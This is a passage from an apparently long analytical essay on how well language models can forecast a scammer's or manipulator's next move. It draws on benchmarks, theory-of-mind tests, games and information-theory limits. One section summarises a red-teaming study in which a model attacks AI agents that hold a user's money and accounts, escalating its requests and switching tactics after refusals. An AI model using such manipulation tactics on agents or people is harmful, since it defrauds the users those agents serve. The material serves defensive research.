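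But the models received everything up to the comment just before the first toxic one, when the tension was often obvious. The researchers had also left out 34 of 198 toxic discussions because they turned toxic without warning. Those are the hardest to forecast, and they would still occur in deployment. The result also depended heavily on the alarm threshold. Qwen's F1 was 0.90 at a threshold of 0.3 but 0.64 at 0.5. On a separate set of GitHub discussions, its best F1 was 0.80.

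These results suggest that zero-shot models can recognise rising tension in a conversation, but they don't show that the models could have warned anyone several comments earlier. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (Yuan, De Kock and Leckie, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring forecasts separately at each distance from one to five comments before the event. All the models it tested did better as the event approached. A scam benchmark could report results the same way, which would be more informative than a single average alert time.

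Yuan and colleagues also show that a model can rank risk slightly better than guessing and still raise alarms badly. They trained RoBERTa on GitHub discussions and tested it on Reddit. Averaged over several training-set sizes, its AUPR was 56.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. But its F1, averaged over derailed and civil discussions, was 34.5%, well below the 50% for guessing. The model kept some ability to rank the discussions, but the alarm threshold chosen for GitHub was wrong for Reddit. Someone who moved a tracker from job scams to romance scams would need to choose a new threshold using romance-scam conversations.

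#### Tension that later subsides

Many tense arguments cool down by themselves, and people seem to be better than models at anticipating this. The volunteers in *Wait! There's a Way Out* raised less than half as many false alarms as the fine-tuned Gemma 2, and Kim and colleagues report that the volunteers and the model had similar overall accuracy. In their first scored round, the volunteers raised false alarms in 24.4% of the civil discussions and caught 48.9% of the attacks. With practice, they improved on both measures in the second round.

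The sample is small. Nine volunteers each judged ten discussions per round, and about half of the discussions stayed civil, so the second round's false-alarm rate of 15.6% means seven false alarms in 45 judgements. If the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 29%. The whole interval is below the model's 36.2%, so the volunteers' advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

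The estimated tension fell after 61% of the model's alarms but only 24% of the volunteers' alarms. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that people anticipate recovery. Part of the difference may be regression to the mean, because the model itself produced the tension estimates. A model that raises an alarm when its own estimate is unusually high will often give a lower estimate next time, even if the discussion has not improved. The volunteers' alarms didn't depend on that estimate, so regression to the mean would affect them less.

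Kim and colleagues then made the model delay raising an alarm whenever most of ten simulated replies looked calm. On the full test set, this cut the false alarm rate from 34.3% to 26.7% and left accuracy at 70.9%, but the share of attacks caught fell from 76.1% to 68.4%. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, had already used generated continuations to predict how a discussion would end, but not to decide when to raise an alarm.

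Raising the alarm threshold alone would have achieved most of this. A threshold chosen to give the same false-alarm rate caught 66.8% of attacks, with an accuracy of 70.0%. The researchers needed the test answers to choose that threshold, which a real system wouldn't have, so the comparison slightly favours the threshold. Even so, knowing when to wait helped much less than the fall in false alarms would lead one to expect.

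A scam tracker can't treat friendly messages as a sign of recovery. Better signs might be that Ruth has refused to pay, contacted the real company or stopped replying. *PreScam* records whether each scammer succeeded, so a builder could test whether a tracker lowers its estimate in failed scams and keeps it high in successful ones.

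## Inferring what the other party thinks, and using it to predict

A friendly message from Daniel could mean that he has given up on Ruth's money or that he is waiting for her to relax. To tell which, a forecaster could first infer what Daniel believes and wants, then use that to predict his next move. For example, it could infer that he thinks Ruth is ready to pay, then predict that he will ask for a fee tonight.

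A forecaster can fail at either step. If it wrongly infers that Daniel still doubts Ruth's interest, it will predict another day of praise, which would be sensible if he did doubt it. It could also infer his state of mind correctly and still wrongly predict that he will send a contract. To find out which step is at fault, researchers can give a model a correct description of the other party's state of mind and check whether its predictions improve.

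### Naming a state of mind and choosing what comes next

Yadav and colleagues tested inference and forecasting separately in *DialToM*, using real counselling sessions, emotional support chats and conversations in which one person asks another to donate to charity. In the inference task, a model reads an excerpt and picks the best description of a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust from four options. In the forecasting task, it is given only a profile containing all six descriptions and picks the real continuation from four options. The researchers withheld the conversation so that models couldn't pick the continuation just by matching topic or wording.

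The profile always describes the person receiving the counselling, the support or the request. In Ruth's conversation, that would be Ruth, not Daniel. The task therefore tests whether a model can connect a state of mind with what people say next, which is only part of forecasting a manipulator.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for eight of the 14 models, which date from 2024 and 2025. Each range covers the three kinds of conversation.

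| Model | Inferring the state | Choosing the continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 25 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98–99 | 80–87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97–99 | 10–12 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95–98 | 18–29 |
| GPT-5 | 93–95 | 15–17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93–94 | 6–13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92–97 | 20–38 |
| Mistral 24B | 61–74 | 5–8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27–35 | 7–17 |

Eleven of the 14 models averaged over 80% on inference, but 12 averaged under 25% on forecasting. Gemini 3 Pro was the clear exception, averaging about 83% on forecasting. Yadav and colleagues conclude that most models can recognise mental states but struggle to use them. They found no significant straight-line correlation between the two scores, but the correlation between the models' ranks was 0.67, so models that were better at inference tended to be better at forecasting.

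Trust was the hardest of the six attributes for most models to infer. GPT-4.1 inferred trust correctly 78% of the time and each of the other five at least 96% of the time. This matters for scams, because a manipulator often waits until the target trusts him before asking for money.

The human scores on the inference task are hard to interpret. Crowd workers were right only 24% to 32% of the time, which is close to guessing. In one question, a person agrees to donate half of $2, and the correct answer is that they intend to donate $1. Most people would probably get this right. Yadav and colleagues attribute the low scores to wrong options that were hard to rule out, because workers who made a mistake usually chose the same wrong option. But professional checkers agreed closely about the right answers, so an error in recording or matching the workers' answers seems at least as likely.

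### Scores worse than guessing

A model that couldn't use the profiles at all should still score about 25% on the forecasting task. Mistral 24B got eight of the 136 counselling questions right, when about 34 would be expected from guessing. Luck would almost never produce a score that low, so the model must have been choosing wrong options for some systematic reason. The test therefore measures more than an inability to forecast.

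The most likely reason is that real people spoke the right continuation, while GPT-4o wrote the three wrong ones. In one counselling question, the profile describes a client who wants to fit in with friends at parties but doesn't want to disappoint their family. In the real continuation, the client says haltingly that alcohol is "just there" and trails off. In one wrong option, the counsellor asks whether peer pressure makes it hard to refuse a drink, and the client says it sometimes does. The invented exchange fits the profile at least as well and is much tidier. A model that tends to choose tidy text, or text like its own, would often get such questions wrong.

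This tendency would also help explain why the same models did so well on inference. GPT-4o wrote all four options in that task, including the right one, so choosing text in its style would not lower a model's score.

Scores are much higher on the easy version of the forecasting task, which takes its wrong options from unrelated parts of the data. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to obvious differences in topic. But these wrong options appear to be real dialogue too, so the easy version also removes the difference in authorship between right and wrong options, and either change could have raised the scores.

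In another test, the researchers gave three models the full conversation as well as the profile. On a sample of 100 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 28% to 65%, but GPT-5 reached only 22.5% and Mistral 24B only 15.8%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 and Mistral lack the underlying ability. A tendency to pick the invented options would also explain why the two did worse than guessing even with the full conversation.

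Some evidence suggests that Mistral 24B can use the profiles. When the researchers rewrote the profiles to contradict the conversation and added the option "none of the above", Mistral chose that option 97% to 99% of the time, more often than Gemini 3 Pro did. In a separate check with the original profiles, it wrongly chose "none" in at most 1% of cases. A model that couldn't relate states of mind to speech could hardly do this. Mistral seems able to reject continuations that contradict a profile but unable to pick the real one from several that roughly fit.

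People also found the real continuation hard to identify. The checkers' agreement scores were 0.24 to 0.37 for the real option and 0.57 to 0.92 for the wrong ones. When the researchers removed questions without a clear answer, counselling lost the most questions, with 136 of 400 left.

A licensed counsellor then answered 20 of the remaining counselling questions, all correctly. A co-author with experience of assessing such dialogues and Gemini 3 Pro each got 80%. The counsellor's score is good evidence that a specialist can find the answers, though with only 20 questions its 95% confidence interval extends down to 83%. It doesn't show how the counsellor found them, since someone who has spent years listening to clients may recognise how real ones talk even without the profile.

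As a further control, researchers could show the models the options without any profile and see whether they choose the same wrong ones. They could also have GPT-4o rewrite the real continuation in its own style, so that authorship is no longer a clue. If most models still scored far below Gemini 3 Pro, the case that they can't use mental states would be much stronger.

### What Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning passes on

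Yadav and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning to weaker models. On the counselling questions, Mistral 24B's score rose from 5.9% to 60%, and the smaller Mistral Nemo's from 6.6% to 49%. With GPT-5's reasoning, they reached only 7% and 12%. The researchers see this as evidence that Gemini has a way of reasoning about mental states that other models can follow.

The reasoning may have revealed the answers. The researchers hid references to the options and cut the final sentences, but the published examples still contain words from the option Gemini favoured. One quotes a client saying "Um, okay, so my asthma", which a weaker model could look for among the options. GPT-5's reasoning wouldn't help in this way, because GPT-5 usually chose the wrong option. A fairer test would remove every quotation and close paraphrase.

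Part of Gemini's own score may come from working out how the test was built. In one example, it reasons that the profile in such datasets is usually an interpretation of the correct conversation. The transcripts are public, but Gemini is less likely to have relied on memory of them, because it usually rejected the real continuation once the profile contradicted it.

Gemini's reasoning seemed more careful than GPT-5's. Claude Opus 4.8 graded 50 pairs of reasoning texts with the models' names hidden, and gave Gemini's an average of 6.0 out of 8 and GPT-5's 3.9. Gemini more often checked its choice against the whole profile, while GPT-5 tended to stop at an option with the right theme.

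### When a reminder is enough

Some models have the relevant knowledge but don't apply it unless prompted. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, define the difference as:

gap = accuracy at recognising mental states − accuracy at applying them

They tested three fairly small open models. On SimpleToM, a set of short stories, Llama-3.1-8B recognised characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two options, so this is again well below guessing. The model may have based its predictions on all the information in the story rather than only on what the character knew. Similarly, a model told that Daniel is a scammer could correctly infer that Ruth doesn't know this and still predict that she will report him.

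Reminding Llama of the character's mental state raised its score to 63.2%. This corrected much of the original failure without further training, but the score was still only 13 points better than guessing. The gap was about 70 points for Llama on SimpleToM but no more than 8.5 points for any of the three models on OpenToM, another set of stories, so one result from *DialToM* or SimpleToM can't show how large the gap would be for a scam.

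### An opponent whose beliefs are known

Nobody can check a model's account of what Daniel believes. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) avoided this problem by having language models play repeated hide-and-seek against computer programs. In each round, both players choose one of two places at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's score is the reverse. Some programs follow simple habits, such as repeating a choice that has just won. Others form beliefs about what the language model will do, and the more advanced of these also model how it learns.

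For the programs that form beliefs, the researchers know two numbers in every round. One is the program's belief, meaning the probability it gives to the model choosing a particular place. The other is its action probability, the chance that the program will choose that place itself. Xie and colleagues describe the model's task as a chain:

history → forecast → best response → choice → payoff

For Ruth, the history is the first five turns, and the forecast is the chance that Daniel is about to ask for money. The best response might be to stop and phone the real company. Her choice is what she actually does, and the payoff is what she keeps or loses. A good payoff doesn't show that the forecast was good, since Ruth might keep her $150 only because her phone battery died.

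The researchers score forecasts by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the forecast and the program's true action probability. Unlike a Brier score, this contains no error due to chance. They score choices by regret:

regret = expected payoff of the best choice − expected payoff of the choice made

Suppose a hider has a 70% chance of choosing the shed and a 30% chance of choosing the barn. A seeker's expected payoff is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for looking in the shed and −0.4 for looking in the barn. Looking in the barn therefore has a regret of 0.8, even if the hider is there. If the chance of the shed were only 51%, the regret would be 0.04. Regret penalises a wrong choice more when the opponent is more predictable.

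#### Supplying the true belief

The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the history of a match and either its own earlier estimate of the opponent's belief or the opponent's actual belief. The test covered 54 decisions from six recorded matches.

| Belief supplied | Best choice made | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4's own estimate | 36 of 54 (66.7%) | 0.043 |
| The true belief | 52 of 54 (96.3%) | 0.015 |

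Average regret fell by 0.187 (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.270). The true belief also led to much lower regret than a belief taken from another match, so GPT-5.4 was using the information and not just benefiting from an extra number in the prompt.

GPT-5.4 was poor at working out the belief by itself. In a separate set of 24 matches, its estimates had an error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for always guessing 50%. The history did contain useful information, since a predictor trained on other matches forecast the programs' actions with an error of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4. However, the predictor had practice that GPT-5.4 lacked. When the researchers supplied the exact rules the opponent followed, GPT-5.4's action probabilities were almost perfect on 52 of 54 decisions, so calculation wasn't the main obstacle.

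Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model fine-tuned to predict the programs' action probabilities, also did worse without information about its opponent. Its error was 0.012 when the researchers gave it the opponent's type and settings, and 0.052 when they withheld them. Ruth has to forecast without that information, since she doesn't know whether Daniel is a recruiter or a scammer, let alone which script he follows.

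#### Better play without better forecasts

Models could also improve at the game without learning to forecast well. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good choices. Against one of the more advanced programs, its average score as seeker over 50 rounds rose from −13.5 to +2.3, and its average loss as hider shrank from 14.4 points to 1.2. Another version, also trained to name the opponent's strategy and next action, played better in both roles too, but its forecasts were less accurate than a constant guess, with an error of 0.131 compared with 0.052.

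This is possible because the best choice depends only on which place is more likely. If the hider has a 60% chance of choosing the shed, the seeker will look there whether the forecast is 51% or 99%, even though 99% is badly wrong. Similarly, a warning system that tells Ruth to stop whenever it puts the risk of a demand above 50% could protect her well even if its probabilities were very inaccurate. The errors would matter if she used the probabilities to decide how urgently to act.

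The experiment with supplied beliefs is small, and it used recorded matches, so the model's choices couldn't affect what happened next. The programs' beliefs are also far simpler than whatever Daniel believes about Ruth, since each is a single number.

### Why the two studies point to different steps

Yadav and colleagues conclude that models infer mental states well but use those inferences badly. Xie and colleagues found nearly the opposite for GPT-5.4. The difference in models could explain some of this disagreement, because Yadav and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.4 on *DialToM*, and Xie and colleagues didn't test Gemini 3 Pro on hide-and-seek.

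The tests also differ in which step is hard. In hide-and-seek, the hard step is estimating the opponent's belief from a short list of moves. The opponent's next move follows almost directly from that belief. A hider that expects the seeker to look in the barn will probably go to the shed, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule could make use of the supplied belief. In *DialToM*, people often say what they feel or intend, and the model only has to recognise the best description. Predicting the continuation from the profile is harder, because a client who feels conflicted about drinking could say many different things next.

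Both steps are probably difficult in a scam. Daniel hides his aims, unlike most people in counselling, and knowing that he wants money doesn't settle which request he will make. A forecaster that improves at only one step may therefore still fail.

### Knowing what the other side wants

A negotiator also has to use what it knows to its own advantage. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The buyer and seller bargained over ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty, and each had private preferences about them. In some negotiations, the researchers gave one or both sides a ranked list of what the other wanted.

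The information did little to help the side that received it. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average result improved by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal. The buyer's gain is well outside the margin of error and was almost the same in a repeat with DeepSeek-R1. The seller's loss is less certain and was smaller in the repeat.

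The models' written reasoning shows that they had noticed the other side's priorities. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers scored over 70% on a cumulative measure of how well they identified the seller's preferences. This could mean either that over 70% of the preferences they mentioned were correct or that they had identified about that share of the seller's main ones. Ignorance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the poor results, but the score isn't strong evidence of inference, since the buyers could copy the answers from the prompt. Sellers tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted without getting much in return.

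The prompts may have encouraged this by telling both sides that making a deal was important. But they also told informed agents to use the other side's priorities as leverage and not to give anything away for free. Requiring each agent to write down what it would give and what it would ask for didn't make the deals more efficient. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations ending without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

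The final price depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on how much either side cared about price. If this holds for scams run by AI agents, the first amount "Daniel" mentions may predict his later demands better than a careful account of his aims. An AI agent acting for Ruth might correctly identify what Daniel wants and still give him some of it.

### Persuading without asking

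A persuader may not need an accurate picture of the target's mind. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a persuader tries to make a target choose a particular one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about the proposals. The target starts out favouring a different one. Revealing the right two facts wins it over, but revealing everything leads it to choose the third. To pick the right facts, the persuader has to know what the target values and already knows.

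The persuader could see this information in one condition and had to ask for it or infer it in the other. The table shows how often OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, and human persuaders succeeded. A persuader revealing facts at random would succeed at most about 10% of the time.

| Target | o3, hidden | o3, shown | People, hidden | People, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that follows fixed values | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
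| People given values to act on | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did well only when it could see the target's state of mind. When it couldn't, it asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts per game, while human persuaders asked 6.1 and revealed 2.5. Like GPT-5.4 at hide-and-seek, o3 was better at using information it was given than at obtaining it. Moore and colleagues note that o3's failure could also come from weak planning over several turns or difficulty with an unusually uncooperative target.

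With human targets, o3 succeeded about half the time even when their values were hidden. In the experiment with assigned values, it asked an average of 0.4 questions per game when those values were hidden. Almost none of those conversations would have persuaded the program, so o3 must have succeeded with people for other reasons. Some targets volunteered information, and some may have gone along with the persuader because they saw little difference between the options. When targets had their own values rather than assigned ones, o3 may also have changed what they cared about.

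The results with human targets are less certain than those with the program. The researchers excluded nearly half the games because the target's first choice didn't match the target's own values, which left as few as 18 games in one condition. When the information was hidden, o3's lead over human persuaders wasn't statistically significant in either experiment.

Still, they are a reason not to assume that every move reflects a plan for this target. Daniel may have asked Ruth to fill in a form because he judged that a small commitment would make her more likely to pay, or because he sends the same form to everyone. A forecaster that invents a detailed theory of his thinking could predict his next move less accurately than one that knows his script.

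A builder could test how much inferring a scammer's beliefs improves prediction by having a language model play the scammer, with a private goal and a private record of what it believes about the target. A forecaster would then predict the scammer's next request from the conversation alone, from the conversation plus the forecaster's own account of the scammer's beliefs, and from the conversation plus the private record. If only the private record improved the predictions, the forecaster would need to get better at inferring beliefs. If the record didn't help either, the forecaster might be failing to use it, or the recorded beliefs might have little effect on what the scammer does. The builder could separate these explanations by changing a recorded belief and checking whether the scammer's next message changes.

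## Why many possible strategies make prediction fail

A forecaster that understands what Daniel wants can still be wrong about turn six, because several moves would bring him closer to his goal. Forecasts also fail because they extend too far ahead, because manipulators change course, and because there are few examples of some kinds of scam to learn from. A better model can overcome only some of these problems.

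### When several moves make sense

If a scammer uses one to three of *PreScam*'s nine techniques in a single action, he has 129 combinations to choose from: 9 single techniques, 36 pairs and 84 trios. Most would make little sense at a given point in the conversation, but even if only four are plausible and he is equally likely to use any of them, the best possible forecaster will be right only a quarter of the time.

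Real choices are rarely so even. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits: a fair coin toss has one bit, and a choice between four equally likely moves has two. Fano's inequality turns this uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. If H is the uncertainty that remains after reading the prefix, N is the number of possible moves and e is the chance that the forecaster's single best guess is wrong, then:

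H ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(N − 1)

Here h(e) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong, which equals −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). *Quantum information theory* gives a short proof. Someone who knows the forecaster's guess can find out Daniel's real move in two steps. They first ask whether the guess was right, and the answer gives them at most h(e) bits. If it was right, they know the move. If it was wrong, which happens with probability e, they still have to find out which of the other N − 1 moves he made, and that takes at most log₂(N − 1) bits. H is therefore at most h(e) + e log₂(N − 1).

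With nine techniques and two bits of remaining uncertainty, the smallest possible error rate e is about 0.354, because 0.94 + 0.354 × 3 comes to about 2. No forecaster can be right more than about 65% of the time. For example, a manipulator who followed a known script 60% of the time, and otherwise picked one of the nine techniques at random, would have almost exactly two bits of uncertainty. Always predicting the scripted technique would be the best strategy, and it would be right 64% of the time, because one in nine of the random picks would also match the script.

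The table gives the best possible accuracy for other cases. The second column shows how much lower it is when the uncertainty comes from a few equally likely moves.

| Remaining uncertainty | Best accuracy if the likely moves are equally likely | Ceiling with 9 options | Ceiling with 129 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 50% | 86% | 92% |
| 2 bits | 25% | 65% | 81% |
| 3 bits | 13% | 29% | 70% |

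If uncertainty stays at two bits, the ceiling on accuracy rises with the number of options, because the two bits can then come from one likely move and many very unlikely ones. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) examines this effect in software that predicts a customer's next choice. A builder who pads the list with techniques no scammer would use will therefore calculate too high a ceiling. In practice, a longer list of realistic options usually increases uncertainty. With 129 combinations and four bits, the ceiling falls to 57%.

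The two bits are only an illustration, because no published study appears to have measured the uncertainty about a scammer's next move. Researchers have measured it for other behaviour. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes how Song and colleagues applied this method to records of people's movements and found a ceiling on predictability as high as 93%. Uncertainty is usually estimated by looking for repeated stretches within one sequence. Conversations in *PreScam* are too short for this, averaging fewer than four rounds, so a builder would have to pool conversations from many scammers.

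An easier way to estimate the uncertainty is to divide a forecaster's average log score by 0.693, which converts it to bits. But the score also includes the forecaster's own mistakes, so it overstates the uncertainty, and a better model could beat the accuracy ceiling calculated from it. Any such ceiling also depends on what the forecaster can read. If it had the messages Daniel sent to forty other jobseekers, much less uncertainty might remain about what he will send to Ruth.

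Forecasts can also be poor when the opponent has few possible moves. In hide-and-seek, the opponent had only two places to choose from, but GPT-5.4's forecasts had about three times as much error as a trained predictor's.

### Predicting several moves in a row

Suppose a forecaster has a 0.7 chance of predicting each of Daniel's next three moves, and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets the whole sequence right is:

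0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

If a forecaster is right 70% of the time on each move, and its errors are independent, it will predict three moves in a row correctly about 34% of the time and five in a row about 17% of the time. To get all three right 70% of the time, it would need to be right about 89% of the time on each move.

Errors in a real scam are probably not independent. A forecaster that recognises Daniel's script may get all three moves right, while one that mistakes it for another script may get all three wrong. With 70% accuracy on each move, a forecaster could get the whole sequence right as often as 70% of the time or as rarely as 10%. A published hit rate therefore doesn't measure how often a model foresees a whole scam. Sun and colleagues could have reported the share of conversations in which a forecast had every remaining action in the right order, but they didn't.

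Ruth's replies add to the problem. If Daniel has three reasonable moves each time and Ruth has three possible replies, his next three moves and her two replies in between can produce 243 different conversations.

Forecasting further ahead can still be easier if the forecast doesn't have to be exact. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which scam conversations typically moved from building trust to creating urgency and then to extracting something. A forecaster could be confident that Daniel will ask for money or documents within a week without knowing whether his next message will be a compliment or a deadline.

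### Manipulators who adapt

Matching pennies is the standard example of a game in which being predictable is a disadvantage. Two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins match, and the other player wins if they differ. If the matcher can tell that the opponent will play heads, the opponent does better to switch to tails, but the matcher can anticipate that too. The only stable solution is for both to choose at random with equal chances, so no forecast can be right more than half the time on average.

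A tool that warns Ruth about Daniel's next request is in the matcher's position. If Daniel can run the same tool and sees it predict that he will ask for a fee, he can ask for her passport instead. Even an excellent model could be wrong every time if the manipulator sees each forecast before acting and always has an equally good alternative.

Daniel's alternatives are usually not equally good, so avoiding the forecast reduces what he gains. Suppose a fee is worth $150 to him and a passport photograph $50. The tool can warn Ruth about only one of them, she refuses whatever it warns her about, and neither side knows the other's choice in advance. Daniel's best strategy is to ask for the fee only 25% of the time, while the tool should warn about the fee 75% of the time. He asks for the photograph more often because the tool usually warns about the fee. The warning matches his request in only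 37.5% of cases, but his average gain falls from $150 to $37.50. A low hit rate can therefore mean that the manipulator is settling for less in order to avoid the forecasts.

If Daniel is an AI agent, he may be bad at randomising. *Failure to Mix* (2025) gave language models a version of matching pennies in which a match on heads won $1.50 and a match on tails won $1.00. The matcher's best strategy is to play heads 40% of the time. The models' behaviour varied widely and seemed to depend on the framing. Given a different description of nearly the same game, they were much less likely to consider the game-theory solution. They tried to out-guess the opponent instead, with erratic results.

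*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) used a more complex game in which the best strategy is to play as randomly as possible. Weaker models tended to play deterministically whatever the prompt, and even strong ones stopped randomising against weaker opponents. These habits should make AI manipulators easier to predict than game theory suggests. But both studies date from 2025, and a criminal could have a separate program pick each move at random.

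Most manipulators respond to the target, even though they have no forecast to evade. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks on AI agents that can spend a user's money and open the user's accounts. GPT-5.4 played the attacker in 320 simulated tasks. Its plan generally began with small requests and moved on to larger ones, with casual conversation in between. When the agent refused, the attacker could change its approach, for example from urgency to an emotional appeal. To predict that appeal, a forecaster would first have to predict the refusal. The simulated scammers that Yuan and colleagues studied also adapted their combinations of tactics to the victim's replies.

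He and colleagues repeated some of their tests three times with identical settings. The attacker's messages are partly random, so the results varied, with an average standard deviation of 7 percentage points in the attack success rate. This is modest for such small sets of tasks. But two attacks can succeed through different moves, so a stable success rate doesn't mean that the attacker's moves were predictable.

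Attackers can also learn from one conversation to the next. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to defend itself against an attacker that revised its plans after seeing what had worked. Attacks on the trained model succeeded in 40% of a reduced set of test tasks, compared with 62.5% when the attacker in training didn't revise its plans. The experiment measured defence, not forecasting, but a forecaster trained on a fixed collection of old scams may have the same weakness.

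Real scammers can also end the conversation. *Beyond the Prank* (2026) interviewed people who waste the time of technical-support scammers. If these people don't respond convincingly to a demand for money, the scammer hangs up at once and will probably block their number. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* describes scammers who screen their targets and drop conversations that look suspicious or unprofitable. A forecaster's list of moves should therefore include "he stops replying". This move depends heavily on what Ruth writes, and *PreScam* doesn't count it as an action to predict.

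### Scams with few examples

Job scams make up 31.6% of *PreScam*, or about 3,700 conversations, and phishing another 12.3%. The other 18 categories average about 360 conversations each, and some must have far fewer.

At the average length, 360 conversations contain about 1,030 steps from one round to the next. With 129 combinations of techniques, there are 16,641 possible steps from one combination to another, so a model trained on one of these categories would have examples of at most about one in 16. If the builder counts only single techniques, there are 81 possible steps, with an average of about 13 examples each. Scammers use some techniques much more than others, so the rare steps would still have hardly any examples. Broader labels make the patterns easier to learn but the forecasts less specific.

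Poor forecasts for rare scams are also easy to miss. Job scams and phishing make up 44% of the conversations, so they weigh heavily in any overall average. A builder can report each category separately, but small differences between categories could easily be due to chance. If a model covers the next action in 60% of 50 test cases from a rare category, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points.

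These counts matter most for fine-tuned models, but no model's training data will include a scam that someone invented last month. This problem shrinks as researchers collect more examples, unlike the problem of predicting a manipulator's random choices.

### What makes scammers predictable

Scammers also have good reasons to repeat themselves, since it costs almost nothing to reuse a script that has worked. Criminologists use crime-script analysis to break a crime into its usual steps. Kim and colleagues applied it to their Korean phone scams, calculating a standardised residual for each transition from one intent to the next:

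residual = (observed count − expected count) ÷ standard deviation of the prediction error

Of the 251 transitions that met the study's threshold for significance (a residual of 2 or more), 28 had residuals above 20, and the highest was 74.

A transition with a high residual is more common than chance would explain, but it is not necessarily likely. After one intent, the scammers moved to a second intent 39 times and to a third intent 30 times. Both transitions have residuals above 20, but a forecaster that always predicted the more common one would be right at most 57% of the time. For another intent, the two most common transitions in the published list occurred 332 and 122 times, so the limit is 73%. Any transitions from these intents that the list omits would lower these limits. A model that reads the whole call could do better than one that knows only the last step.

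Kim and colleagues conclude that scammers carry out the same strategies in a fixed order, but their counts suggest that the order is less fixed. One pair of intents occurred 39 times in one order and 36 times in the other, so a forecaster may know both steps and still have little idea which comes first.

Yuan and colleagues found regularities in simulated scams too, after grouping the scammers' tactics into ten families. Scammers tried to move the victim to a private channel in 81% of the Chinese dialogues and 84% of the English ones, so a forecaster that predicted such an attempt at some point in the dialogue would usually be right. Urgency was less consistent, appearing in 51% of the Chinese dialogues and 78% of the English ones, so a forecaster that had learned its frequency in one language would misjudge it in the other.

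Some of this regularity comes from the researchers' instructions. Their example prompt tells the model playing the scammer to steer the victim to another app and pressure them with a deadline. Yuan and colleagues also labeled whole dialogues with the families, so the percentages don't show which tactic came first. Their transition analysis estimates how victims respond to each tactic, but a forecaster has to predict the scammer's next tactic.

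Language models may order the steps of a scam differently from people. He and colleagues asked three models to write attack plans and compared them with plans by people who had consulted anti-fraud specialists. In the models' plans, the scammer often asked for unrealistic sums without building up to them. At best, these plans succeeded 31.3% of the time against Qwen3-8B, compared with 84.3% for the human plans. A forecaster trained on model-planned scams might therefore predict large demands too early.

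### Telling uncertainty from model error

In the expected squared error given earlier, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), the first term is the forecaster's own mistake and the second is uncertainty that no forecaster with the same information can remove. This separation is hard to apply because nobody knows q, the true chance that Daniel asks for a fee.

If Kim and colleagues' test was fair, all the error that fine-tuning removed from the best Korean model was avoidable. But the improvement doesn't show how much of the remaining error is avoidable.

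#### Accepting several answers

Annotators could read Ruth's conversation up to turn five and list every request that Daniel might reasonably make next. A researcher would then count how many of a model's wrong forecasts were on the list. If most were, the main reason for the errors would be that Daniel had several reasonable next moves. A very long list would include almost any forecast, so the researcher should also check how often requests from a generic job-scam script appear on it.

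No one appears to have done this for manipulation. *PreScam* accepts only the recorded continuation as correct, and *DialToM* left out questions with more than one good answer.

#### Asking experts to forecast the same cases

The comparison with fraud investigators suggested earlier would also help show whether the model's errors are avoidable. If the investigators predicted more accurately than the model, the model could in principle improve by at least the difference. If they did no better, the remaining errors might be unavoidable, or the investigators and the model might both be missing something.

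No one appears to have published a comparison of people and language models at predicting a scammer's next move. The closest is *PersuasiveToM*, which tests milder persuasion. Students outperformed GPT-4o on it, which shows that some of the model's errors came from its own limitations rather than from the unpredictability of the task.

#### Using opponents with known probabilities

*On Predictability of Time Series* (2018) tested ways of estimating predictability on artificial sequences, for which the researchers could work out the right answer. For one kind of sequence, the best possible accuracy is:

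p + (1 − p) ÷ m

The same formula applies to a manipulator who follows a script with probability p and otherwise picks at random from m moves. For the example above, it gives 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 9, or 64%. If a model predicted his moves correctly 50% of the time, the 14-point gap would be the model's own error.

Xie and colleagues used opponents with known probabilities in hide-and-seek, but no one appears to have used them in manipulative conversations. Simulated scams make this possible because a researcher could stop one after turn five, have the model playing the scammer write turn six 100 times, and count how many versions contain a request. This would estimate the scammer's true probability of making a request to within about ten percentage points, and the researcher could then compare the forecaster's probability with that estimate. Yuan and colleagues and He and colleagues both built simulations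 that would suit this test, but neither group reports running it.

#### Comparing with people who have nothing to hide

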